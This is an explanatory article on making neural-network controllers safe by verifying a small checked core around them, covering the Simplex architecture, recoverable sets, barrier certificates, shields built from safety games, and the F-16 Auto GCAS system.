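# Verifying only the safety-critical parts of systems built on neural networks

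## What does it mean to verify only the safety-critical part?

Verifying only the safety-critical part is an approach to building machines and software that act on the decisions of a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training, either through trial and error or from examples. Networks fly drones and steer cars, often better than hand-written programs do, but nobody can tell from the parameters what a large network will do in a new situation. Engineers who take this approach do not verify the network itself. They add a small component, called the checked core, that can overrule the network, and they prove that this core keeps the whole system out of specified kinds of harm.

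The main alternative is full distillation, in which engineers replace the whole network with a simpler program that imitates it and that they can verify from end to end. Such a program often performs worse than the network, which is why combining an unverified network with a verified core attracts interest.

### Policies, specifications and proofs

Take a delivery robot that carries parcels along city pavements. Several times a second its controller receives the observed state (position, speed, battery charge, distances to nearby objects) and returns an action, such as a speed and a steering angle. A function from observed state to action is a policy, and it is a neural policy if the function is a neural network. The action changes the robot's situation, the sensors observe a new state, and the policy runs again. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one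 turn of this loop as

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the current state and u(x) is the action the network computes from it. F describes how the machine would move without that action, and B describes how the action changes the motion. The term ε is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and δ is the length of the time step.

A specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Formal verification means proving that the specification holds in every case covered by a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The model might consist of the equation above, together with the permitted starting states and disturbances. For a neural policy, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as showing that, from every starting state in a given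 set, the policy acting in its environment produces only trajectories that satisfy the specification.

The word "every" separates this from testing. A tester runs the robot through a million situations, on the street or in simulation, and looks for a failure. The tester can steer the search towards the situations that look most dangerous, but even if it finds nothing, the robot could still fail in a situation nobody tried. Industry relies widely on this kind of sampling because it scales to large systems, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes, although it gives no formal guarantee.

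### Why large networks resist proof

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which outputs its input unchanged if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once an analyst knows which units are on (those with positive input), the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to verify. But 300 units can have up to 2^300 on-off patterns, about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. Modern verifiers avoid listing the patterns by computing upper and lower bounds on the output over a whole region of inputs at once. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem in two, either by dividing the region or by considering one unit's on and off cases separately, and compute new bounds for each part.

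This works well on many networks, but probably no method can be fast on all of them. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a benchmark that turns formulas of 3-SAT, a logic puzzle at least as hard as a large class of search problems, into small ReLU networks. A formula has a solution exactly when some permitted input pushes its network's output past a threshold. A verifier that was fast on every such network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and computer scientists generally believe that no such algorithm exists.

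Manino's benchmark belongs to a yearly contest of verification tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The questions about larger networks are narrower, however, so this score does not mean the problem is nearly solved. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but each of its 18 questions is only whether limited changes to the pixels of one given picture can change the label. The networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and their questions cover wide ranges of flight situations. Where the question covers every state of a control system within fixed bounds, the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and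 the systems have two to six state variables. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to what verifiers can do. A claim about a robot has to cover many situations, so it is closer to the questions about the small networks.

Verifying a robot also involves the world it acts in. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) distinguishes open-loop verification, which checks the network's outputs for given inputs, from closed-loop verification, which treats the network as a controller inside a moving system and checks how that system behaves over time. A common closed-loop method starts from the set of all permitted starting states, computes a set that contains every state reachable one step later, and repeats the computation from that set. The exact sets are too complicated to represent, so each computed set is somewhat too large, and the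 excess can build up from step to step. Eventually a computed set may overlap the danger zone even though no real trajectory enters it, and the tool then returns no verdict.

Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle" for such proofs. They compared six tools, including their own, on twelve standard problems with at most 12 state variables and 50 time steps. Their tool certified six of the eight specifications that hold. No tool certified the other two, which involved a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking problem with only four. By comparison, a 20-minute delivery at ten decisions a second has 12,000 time steps.

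A barrier certificate avoids the limit on steps by giving a guarantee for any length of time. It is a function of the state whose sign separates provably safe states from unsafe ones, and its value never crosses zero as the system moves. But the proof must hold throughout the state space, and the contest's networks for that kind of question had a few thousand parameters.

Most real controllers are far larger than the networks that closed-loop proofs can handle. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) says these proofs work for networks with hundreds of neurons and describes direct verification of motion planners with millions as intractable. Most closed-loop tools also take a short list of state variables as input, so a policy that works from camera images needs a mathematical model of the camera before the proof can begin.

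Language models raise the same difficulty in another form. They read and produce text as sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), and Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model from outside would have to try them all in the worst case. Tools that look inside the model do not yet scale to a complete language model, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify properties of individual layers, mainly in the small model GPT-2.

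### Three choices

Engineers who still want a guarantee can verify the network itself, replace it through full distillation, or leave it unverified and verify a core around it.

Verifying the network itself doesn't change its behaviour if the proof succeeds. Developers can train the network to be easier to verify, but much still remains unproved. Of the image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, which were trained for this purpose, the most accurate labelled 85% of test images correctly. The verifier could prove for only 60% that the network would still give the correct label after tiny changes to the pixels. It ran out of time on 14% of the images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

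Full distillation simplifies what has to be verified. Programs that replace neural policies have so far controlled grid worlds, two-dimensional cars and quadrotors, and simulated walking bodies, according to Manganaris and colleagues, who regard more complex environments as an open challenge. Making a controller easier to verify does not have to reduce its performance, however. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses learned controllers that are exactly equivalent to Boolean circuits, which makes them much easier to analyse. It cites evidence that they match conventional networks on hard tasks such as Humanoid, a simulated human-like body.

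In the hybrid design, the network controls the system most of the time. It is the advanced controller, which is high-performing but unverified. The checked core usually contains a monitor, which examines the network's actions, and a simple, verified fallback controller, which takes over when an action is not provably safe. One form of this design is the Simplex architecture, which switches between two complete controllers. Another is a shield, which blocks or replaces single actions. The proof can treat the network as a source of arbitrary actions, so the network's size doesn't affect the proof.

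*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this division of labour for vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models. It proposes concentrating formal reasoning on the components whose correctness people can specify and independently check, and treating the large model as an assistant whose output needs checking. The paper is a research agenda and reports no measurements. The motion-planning work mentioned above puts a related plan into practice. A planner with millions of neurons proposes a path, and a small verified controller keeps the vehicle close to it.

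### How little the checked core may need to know

To deliver quickly, the robot's policy must choose routes, judge which kerbs the robot can climb, and predict whether the group outside the café will step aside. Writing a specification that covers all of this would be infeasible, which is why the policy is a trained network.

Showing that the robot will never hit a person may take only a few numbers. Suppose the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and at most 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes act. It then travels 0.4 metres during the delay and 1 metre while braking, and stops after 1.2 seconds. If people walk at no more than 2 metres per second, a person heading straight for the robot covers up to another 2.4 metres in that time. A monitor that orders full braking as soon as anyone comes within 3.8 metres therefore prevents the robot from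 running into people, whatever commands the network gives. This argument requires no facts about routes, kerbs or cafés.

Engineers who choose the hybrid design assume that avoiding the harm takes much less knowledge than doing the job well. This seems plausible for a robot that can avoid the harm by stopping. It seems much less plausible for a surgical robot, because telling a harmful cut from a necessary one takes nearly as much knowledge as performing the operation.

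The two requirements also differ in logical form. "Never hit a person" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment. "The parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. It has no definite moment of violation, because the parcel might still arrive later. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied (safety) and must visit the break room at least once (liveness).

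The labels describe the form of a requirement, not how much harm is at stake. "The parcel arrives within 30 minutes" is technically a safety property because it fails at a definite moment, when the 30 minutes run out. A robot that never leaves the depot satisfies "never hit a person" but delivers nothing.

### What "safe" means

A proof can establish that a system is safe only in the sense that it meets its written specification under a stated model. For example, no braking rule can prevent people from walking into a stationary robot, so the specification its engineers can prove is that the robot is stationary whenever it touches someone. The model includes a walking speed, a braking force and a sensor that detects everyone within 3.8 metres. If the pavement is icy, or a cyclist is approaching, the braking force or speed may differ from the model, and the robot could hit someone while moving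 even though the proof is valid.

Less visible assumptions also limit what a proof covers. In the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, the equations advance in discrete steps, so the proofs do not cover the instants between steps. The rules of the verification contest need a special clause for rounding because many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, while computers run them with rounded ones. Zheng and colleagues note more generally that a proved property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the whole system's requirements and its assumptions about the environment.

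Whether the hybrid is worth using depends on two questions, the first of which is how much of the network's performance it keeps. The 3.8-metre rule would leave the robot standing still for much of the day on a crowded street. If the checked core could instead cap the speed at half a metre per second, the same arithmetic would require a clearance of only about 1.1 metres, and the robot could keep moving. The fair way to measure this is to compare the network running alone with the verifiable program running alone, and see how much of the difference in performance the hybrid preserves.

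The hybrid loses some guarantees. If a program is simple enough to verify in full, engineers can try to prove anything they can specify about its behaviour, including that it reaches the customer's door. When they instead put a checked core around an unverified network, they can prove only what the core can enforce.

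## How does a verified fallback controller keep an unverified one safe?

The best-known way to build a checked core is the Simplex architecture, which predates today's neural controllers. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan and to Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The 1998 paper was about upgrading control systems that are already running. An engineer with a better controller for a chemical plant, for example, can't be sure the new software is free of bugs and often can't stop the plant to find out. In the Simplex architecture, the old, trusted controller keeps running beside the new one, and a monitor switches control of the plant to the old one if the new one is about to cause harm.

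The new software can be a neural network, with the trusted controller as its fallback. In each control period, the monitor chooses which controller's action the machine carries out. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the advanced controller, which here is the neural network. This is useful because developers retrain neural networks often.

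### The recoverable set and the safety proof

The monitor has to act before the machine reaches an unsafe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore needs a description of the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe.

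Let next(x, u) be the state one control period after state x if the machine carries out action u, and let b(x) be the fallback's action in x. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set R as the largest set of states with two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If x is in R, then next(x, b(x)) is also in R.

The monitor hands control to the fallback when the switching condition holds. This condition must hold whenever next(x, u) lies outside R, where u is the network's proposed action. It may also hold at other times, though switching too early wastes some of the network's performance. The monitor can't guarantee safety if it switches too late.

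The proof is by induction over control periods. Suppose the machine is in R at the start of a period. If the monitor lets the network's action through, the next state is in R, because otherwise the monitor would have switched. If the monitor switches, the machine carries out the fallback's action, and the next state is in R by the second property of R. So a machine that starts in R stays there indefinitely, and by the first property it never reaches an unsafe state.

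The argument holds for every possible u, even if the network is untrained or an attacker is choosing its outputs.

The proof assumes that the monitor knows the current state, that next(x, u) describes the machine correctly, and that the fallback can take over at once. If disturbances such as wind make the next state uncertain, next(x, u) becomes a set of possible states, and the monitor must switch unless the whole set lies in R. To cover the time between control decisions, Damare and colleagues require a switch if the proposed action could lead to an unsafe state at any moment during the coming control period, including its end.

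### A rover approaching an obstacle

For example, a rover might be driving straight towards an obstacle at 10 m/s. Its fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², so the rover needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. The control period is 0.1 seconds, and the network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s².

If the monitor allows this, the rover moves 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres during the period and ends it at 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.2²/10 = 10.404 metres to stop. The total is 11.414 metres, so the monitor must switch to the fallback controller if the gap to the obstacle is smaller than that.

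Suppose the gap is 11.2 metres. If the rover brakes now, it stops after 10 metres. If it accelerates for one period and only then brakes, it hits the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s. But if the network proposes holding a steady speed for that period, the rover needs only 11 metres (1 before braking and 10 to stop), so the monitor could allow the action. The monitor's decision therefore depends on the proposed action as well as the state. The 3.8-metre rule for the delivery robot was cruder because it assumed top speed at all times.

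The calculation also assumes a dry road, since a wet one would lengthen the braking distance.

Phan and colleagues tested a similar rule on a small simulated rover with 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and maximum braking of 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. They added a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams, so a state at top speed is recoverable if the nearest sensor reading is at least 0.41 metres.

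### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the original Simplex architecture stayed in control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. This makes sense for a software upgrade, where a failure suggests a bug that somebody should look at, but less sense for a network that makes only occasional mistakes.

The simplest alternative is to return control as soon as the network's proposed action passes the monitor's test. If the rover has a gap of 11.2 metres and its network keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s², the monitor triggers full braking for four periods, which slows the rover to 8 m/s with 7.6 metres left. Accelerating for one period and then stopping would take 7.534 metres, so the proposed action passes and the network regains control. A tenth of a second later the test fails and the rover brakes fully again.

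Abrupt switching between the controllers, known as chatter, is not unsafe here, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make passengers uncomfortable. The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for letting it keep control. Phan and colleagues' rover returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch for the next four periods. For other systems, they simulate the network's behaviour some way ahead and return control if no switch occurs in the simulation.

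Engineers can choose this rule by trial and error because it doesn't affect the safety proof. The monitor keeps checking every action after the network regains control. But the rule can affect whether the machine finishes its task. A fallback that only braked could leave the rover parked permanently 0.5 metres from a rock. The fallback in this experiment therefore stops, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives until there is enough room to return control.

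### Barrier-based Simplex

Engineers can calculate a rover's recoverable set from a formula for braking distance. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers need another way to find states from which the fallback is safe.

Damare and colleagues use a barrier certificate h, which is positive only where the fallback is provably safe. Their monitor predicts the value of h at the end of the next control period with a Taylor polynomial, which extrapolates from the current value of h and its rates of change. The monitor then subtracts the largest possible prediction error and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the state is so close to its operating limits that the error bound might not apply. Evaluating a polynomial takes far less computation than working out every reachable state in each period.

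They applied this to a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The controller had to keep the solar panels' output voltage within 3% of 480 volts, with a control period of 3.2 milliseconds. The advanced controller was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 units. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage in proportion to the electrical load.

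To see whether the monitor switched too early, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs the monitor switched after 127.4 periods on average, and without it the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. The safety margin was therefore about three periods, or 9 milliseconds.

The monitor never switched from the trained network to the fallback in 100 runs on each of three versions of the microgrid. The network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5, 76.8 and 81.1 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3, 108.8 and 115.7 for the fallback. Nothing went wrong in these runs, so they tested only performance. To test safety, the researchers searched for small changes to the network's input that would make it fail. From 100,000 starting states, they found eight, six and five such cases for the three versions. All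 of them caused a voltage violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the monitor in place.

This version needs an exact model of the microgrid, and it can't handle a battery that changes between charging and discharging during a run. An extended version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), removes both restrictions by allowing several modes of operation and accepting an approximate model if engineers can bound its error. Its neural controllers again ran in simulated microgrids under attack. The voltage stayed within its limits, and the system still switched away from an unsafe controller only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

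### Extending the recoverable set at run time

Finding a barrier certificate is difficult for systems with many state variables. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for computing safe sets in advance scale poorly and often find only a small part of the true recoverable set. The machine is then restricted to fewer states, and the fallback takes over more often than it needs to.

The monitor can instead test states one at a time while the machine is running. Engineers first choose a small set of obviously safe states, such as those where the rover is stationary and clear of obstacles. When the network proposes an action, the monitor computes the next state and simulates the fallback from there. It allows the action if the simulated path avoids every unsafe state and ends in the small safe set. In the rover example, this means simulating about two seconds of braking from 10.2 m/s.

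The induction proof still works. If a state passes the test and the fallback then acts for one period, the machine moves one step along the path the monitor has already simulated, so the new state passes too. The set of states that pass the test therefore has both properties the proof requires, and it can be much larger than the set the engineers started with.

For machines that cannot stop, Hobbs and colleagues suggest other safe sets, such as circling flight for a fixed-wing aircraft and certain orbits for a spacecraft. They also say that if the surroundings change, engineers only have to update the simulation, whereas a set computed in advance would need recomputing. The main drawback of simulation is that errors in the model accumulate along the simulated path, so a long recovery is harder to predict than a short one. A simulation that samples the path at separate moments can also miss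 a violation between samples, unless the monitor adds a margin.

### Black-box Simplex

The fallback itself may not need a proof if the monitor simulates every recovery before relying on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines under computer control. The fallback can be any planner, including another neural network, and it is allowed to make mistakes.

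In each period, the advanced controller proposes an action, and the fallback builds a plan that begins with it. The monitor checks whether the plan is permanently safe, meaning the machine stays safe while it carries out the plan and forever afterwards if it keeps repeating the last command. If so, the monitor stores the plan and the machine carries out the plan's first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the previously stored plan.

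The safety proof is another induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan. Carrying out the first command leaves the rest of the plan permanently safe, and the monitor replaces a stored plan only with another that has passed the check. Engineers still have to get the monitor, its model and the criterion for permanent safety right.

This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about how much control the advanced controller keeps. The advanced controller keeps control in every period if all its actions are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real planners and monitors will rarely meet these conditions, so the theorem is better read as a design target than as a prediction.

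In one simulation, 12 robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The researchers deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. The monitor rejected ten plans, and all the robots arrived, with no two coming closer than 1.724 units.

A second set of simulations had F-16 fighter aircraft fly towards each other across a circle. The advanced controller steered each aircraft straight at its destination. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system mentioned earlier, which analysts have mostly studied with two aircraft. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other when these networks were used alone. The black-box design, which had a required minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe,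 but the black-box design interfered much less with the direct routes because it let the aircraft come within 1,600 feet of each other, while the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, and the black-box design kept a separation of 1,500.5 feet.

The simulation could be too slow in practice. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, which works out to less than four times faster for 15 aircraft. Controllers chose new commands every two seconds, so a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight between commands, while crossing the circle took nearly two minutes. If a check finishes too late, the aircraft stay safe by following their stored plan, but the advanced controller loses control for that period. A working system would probably need faster code or several processors.

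### Neural Simplex

The designs described so far don't change the network, so it can keep repeating the same mistake. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network while the fallback is in control. In each period the network still proposes an action, but the machine doesn't carry it out. Instead, a simulation estimates the action's result, and the training algorithm applies a large penalty if that result is unrecoverable. The safety proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it still holds as the network changes.

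Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum, using two learning algorithms. In one version, they replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the network on the replacement. When they tested these networks without a monitor, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that were instead penalized for their own unrecoverable actions completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without producing one. Apparently, a network trained with a monitor can come to depend on it if the training data leave out the network's mistakes.

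For the rover, the researchers ran the full system from 10,000 random starting points. The monitor switched in 456 of these runs, and the fallback was in control for about 71,000 steps altogether, each of which provided one retraining update. They then tested the network by itself at several stages of retraining, with these results from 1,000 runs each:

| Outcome | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
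|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped much more than another three million steps of ordinary training, probably because retraining concentrates on the situations in which the network fails. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so we can infer little from the table about performance on unfamiliar terrain. The retrained network still proposed an unrecoverable action in eight runs, so the monitor is still necessary.

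Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. They deliberately undertrained its network. The monitor switched to the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs, and after 61 updates to the network it didn't switch in any of the remaining 9,600. The fallback only turns off the insulin pump, because no controller can remove insulin the patient has already received. The proof covers only dangerously low blood sugar, because turning off the pump doesn't prevent high blood sugar. The system relies on the network's training for that.

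### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the longest practical record of any design of this kind. It overrides human pilots to prevent fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller, and the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

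Auto GCAS uses the run-time method. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, Auto GCAS takes control, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

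Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

To find out which activations count as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds from the results. An activation doesn't count as a nuisance if the manoeuvre starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

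The same priorities leave gaps in the protection. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that prevent the manoeuvre from starting during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or after a failure in a supporting subsystem. Pilots can also interrupt it or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The induction proof doesn't cover these cases, because it requires the fallback to take over whenever the next state would be unrecoverable.

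Auto GCAS has a good practical record. Shapiro reports that a test programme completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The system entered service in late 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the company's head in Israel gave the same figures in December 2026, when announcing that Israeli F-16s would receive the system. The US Navy is also about to install it, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

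A count of aircraft saved leaves out those that crashed despite the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions. That figure may not hold when a neural network is flying. Pilots seldom fly towards the ground until the last second, but a badly trained network might do it on every flight and so expose any weakness in the monitor much sooner.

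Fallbacks that each work on their own can also conflict when combined. An unmanned aircraft might have one monitor that keeps it off the ground and another that keeps it inside a permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical threat first, so if both limits are close, the aircraft may avoid the ground by leaving the permitted area. To rule this out, engineers need a recoverable set from which a single manoeuvre respects both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such integrated designs cost more and take longer to develop.

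## How do shields and verified monitors check each action?

When engineers don't have a simple formula like the rover's, they have three main ways to get the test that each proposed action must pass. They can solve a game on a simplified model with finitely many states, construct a function that measures how close the machine is to danger, or derive the test from a proof that a computer has checked. These methods differ in how many harmless actions they block, how much engineers have to trust without proof, and how large a system they can handle.

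### Safety games

Shields began as protection for digital circuits. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small correcting circuit to a chip design that is too complex to verify. One example is a controller for traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may use many sensors and an elaborate method to keep traffic moving, but the shield enforces only three rules. The two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards.

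A program computes a shield by treating safety as a game between two players, the controller and the environment. The controller chooses the machine's actions, and the environment determines everything else, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. The controller loses if the machine ever enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can keep the machine out of unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.

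For example, a cart might be g cells away from a wall, with a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step its controller changes the speed by at most 1, and the cart then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if the new speed is greater than the gap. With gaps from 0 to 10, there are 44 states. The program starts with all of them and repeatedly deletes those from which every possible action leads to a crash or to a deleted state:

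- **Round 1:** At speed 2 the cart can't slow down to less than 1, so it crashes if the gap is 0. At speed 3 it can't slow down to less than 2, so it crashes if the gap is 0 or 1. The program deletes these three states.
- **Round 2:** At speed 3 with a gap of 2, the cart can brake to speed 2, but it then has speed 2 and a gap of 0, a state that is already deleted. The program deletes this state too.
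- **Round 3:** Every remaining state has at least one action that leads to another remaining state, so the program stops.

The 40 remaining states are the winning region. They are the states where g is at least v(v−1)/2, because a cart braking as hard as it can covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 cells before it stops.

The shield allows an action if the next state is in the winning region. For example, if the gap is 3 and the speed is 2, a new speed of 1 leads to a gap of 2, where the cart needs 0 cells to stop, and a new speed of 2 leads to a gap of 1, where it needs 1 cell. The shield allows both. A new speed of 3 leads to a gap of 0, where the cart would need 3 cells, so the shield blocks it.

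Now suppose the track is slippery and a moving cart sometimes slides one cell further than intended. The program must treat the track as an opponent that makes the cart slide whenever this would do harm. A cart at speed 2 needs a gap of at least 2 to be safe, and one at speed 3 needs at least 5. If the gap is 3 and the speed is 2, the shield now allows only a new speed of 1.

The winning region contains every state from which some controller could keep the machine safe, whereas the recoverable set of the Simplex architecture depends on a particular fallback. The region also provides a fallback, because any action that leads back into it can serve as one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is as permissive as the model allows, meaning that it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

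Some rules depend on the past as well as the present. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The tank gains at most 2 litres a second when the valve is open and loses at most 1 when it is closed. To enforce the rule, the program adds a record of recent valve changes to the state, producing a game with 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve may close again. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 before the valve may reopen.

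As with the Simplex proof, engineers have to trust the model, the specification and the measurements that the shield receives. They don't necessarily have to trust the program that solves the game, because they can check its output separately. Bloem and colleagues' tool can pass each shield to a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a finite system. Their traffic-light shield consists of five one-bit memories and 41 logic gates, and a shield for only the first two rules needs three gates.

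### Masking and replacement

A shield can act before or after the network chooses an action. With masking, the shield gives the network a list of permitted actions to choose from. With replacement, the network can propose any action, and the shield substitutes a permitted one if that action isn't permitted. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats projection, which substitutes the permitted action closest to the proposed one, as a separate category.

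When the cart has a gap of 3 and a speed of 2 on a dry track, a mask lists the new speeds 1 and 2. If the network proposes 3, a replacement shield may substitute either speed, while projection gives 2. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the network rank several actions, so the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one.

Masking and replacement are equally safe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both follow from the same maximally permissive strategy, which lists all the safe actions in each situation. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts masks. Replacement works with any algorithm but can bias learning, because the network's reward may come from an action it didn't choose.

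Replacing an output can also make the controller's later outputs harder to interpret. If the traffic-light controller wrongly gives both roads green, the shield has to correct the lights at once, without knowing which permitted output the controller should have given. Bloem and colleagues' shield keeps track of every state that a correct output could have led to and narrows the list as later outputs arrive. When they planted a bug that made the lights change directly from green on the farm road to green on the highway, the shield gave both roads red for one step and then let the controller's outputs through again. Some specifications need a recovery period of several steps. If the controller makes another mistake during that period, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits how far it departs from the controller's outputs.

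### Training with the shield on or adding it later

Engineers can use the shield from the start of training, so that the network never causes a violation while it learns. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. In one test, a simulated car learned to drive round a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the shield did not affect the score but prevented all violations of two rules about when to surface.

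Training results also depend on how the algorithm treats blocked actions. It can penalize the network for proposing them or give them the reward that the substituted action earned. On a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for blocked ones. These tasks were small, and in the grid worlds the shield had an exact model, so the results may not carry over to harder problems.

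Neither treatment guarantees that the trained network will stop proposing unsafe actions. If the network receives the substitute's reward, training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that a replacement shield must remain in place after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) mentions discarding the shield after training as an option, but that gives up the guarantee. It can also make the system much less safe. Phan and colleagues trained pendulum networks on the fallback's actions, and all of them failed without their monitor.

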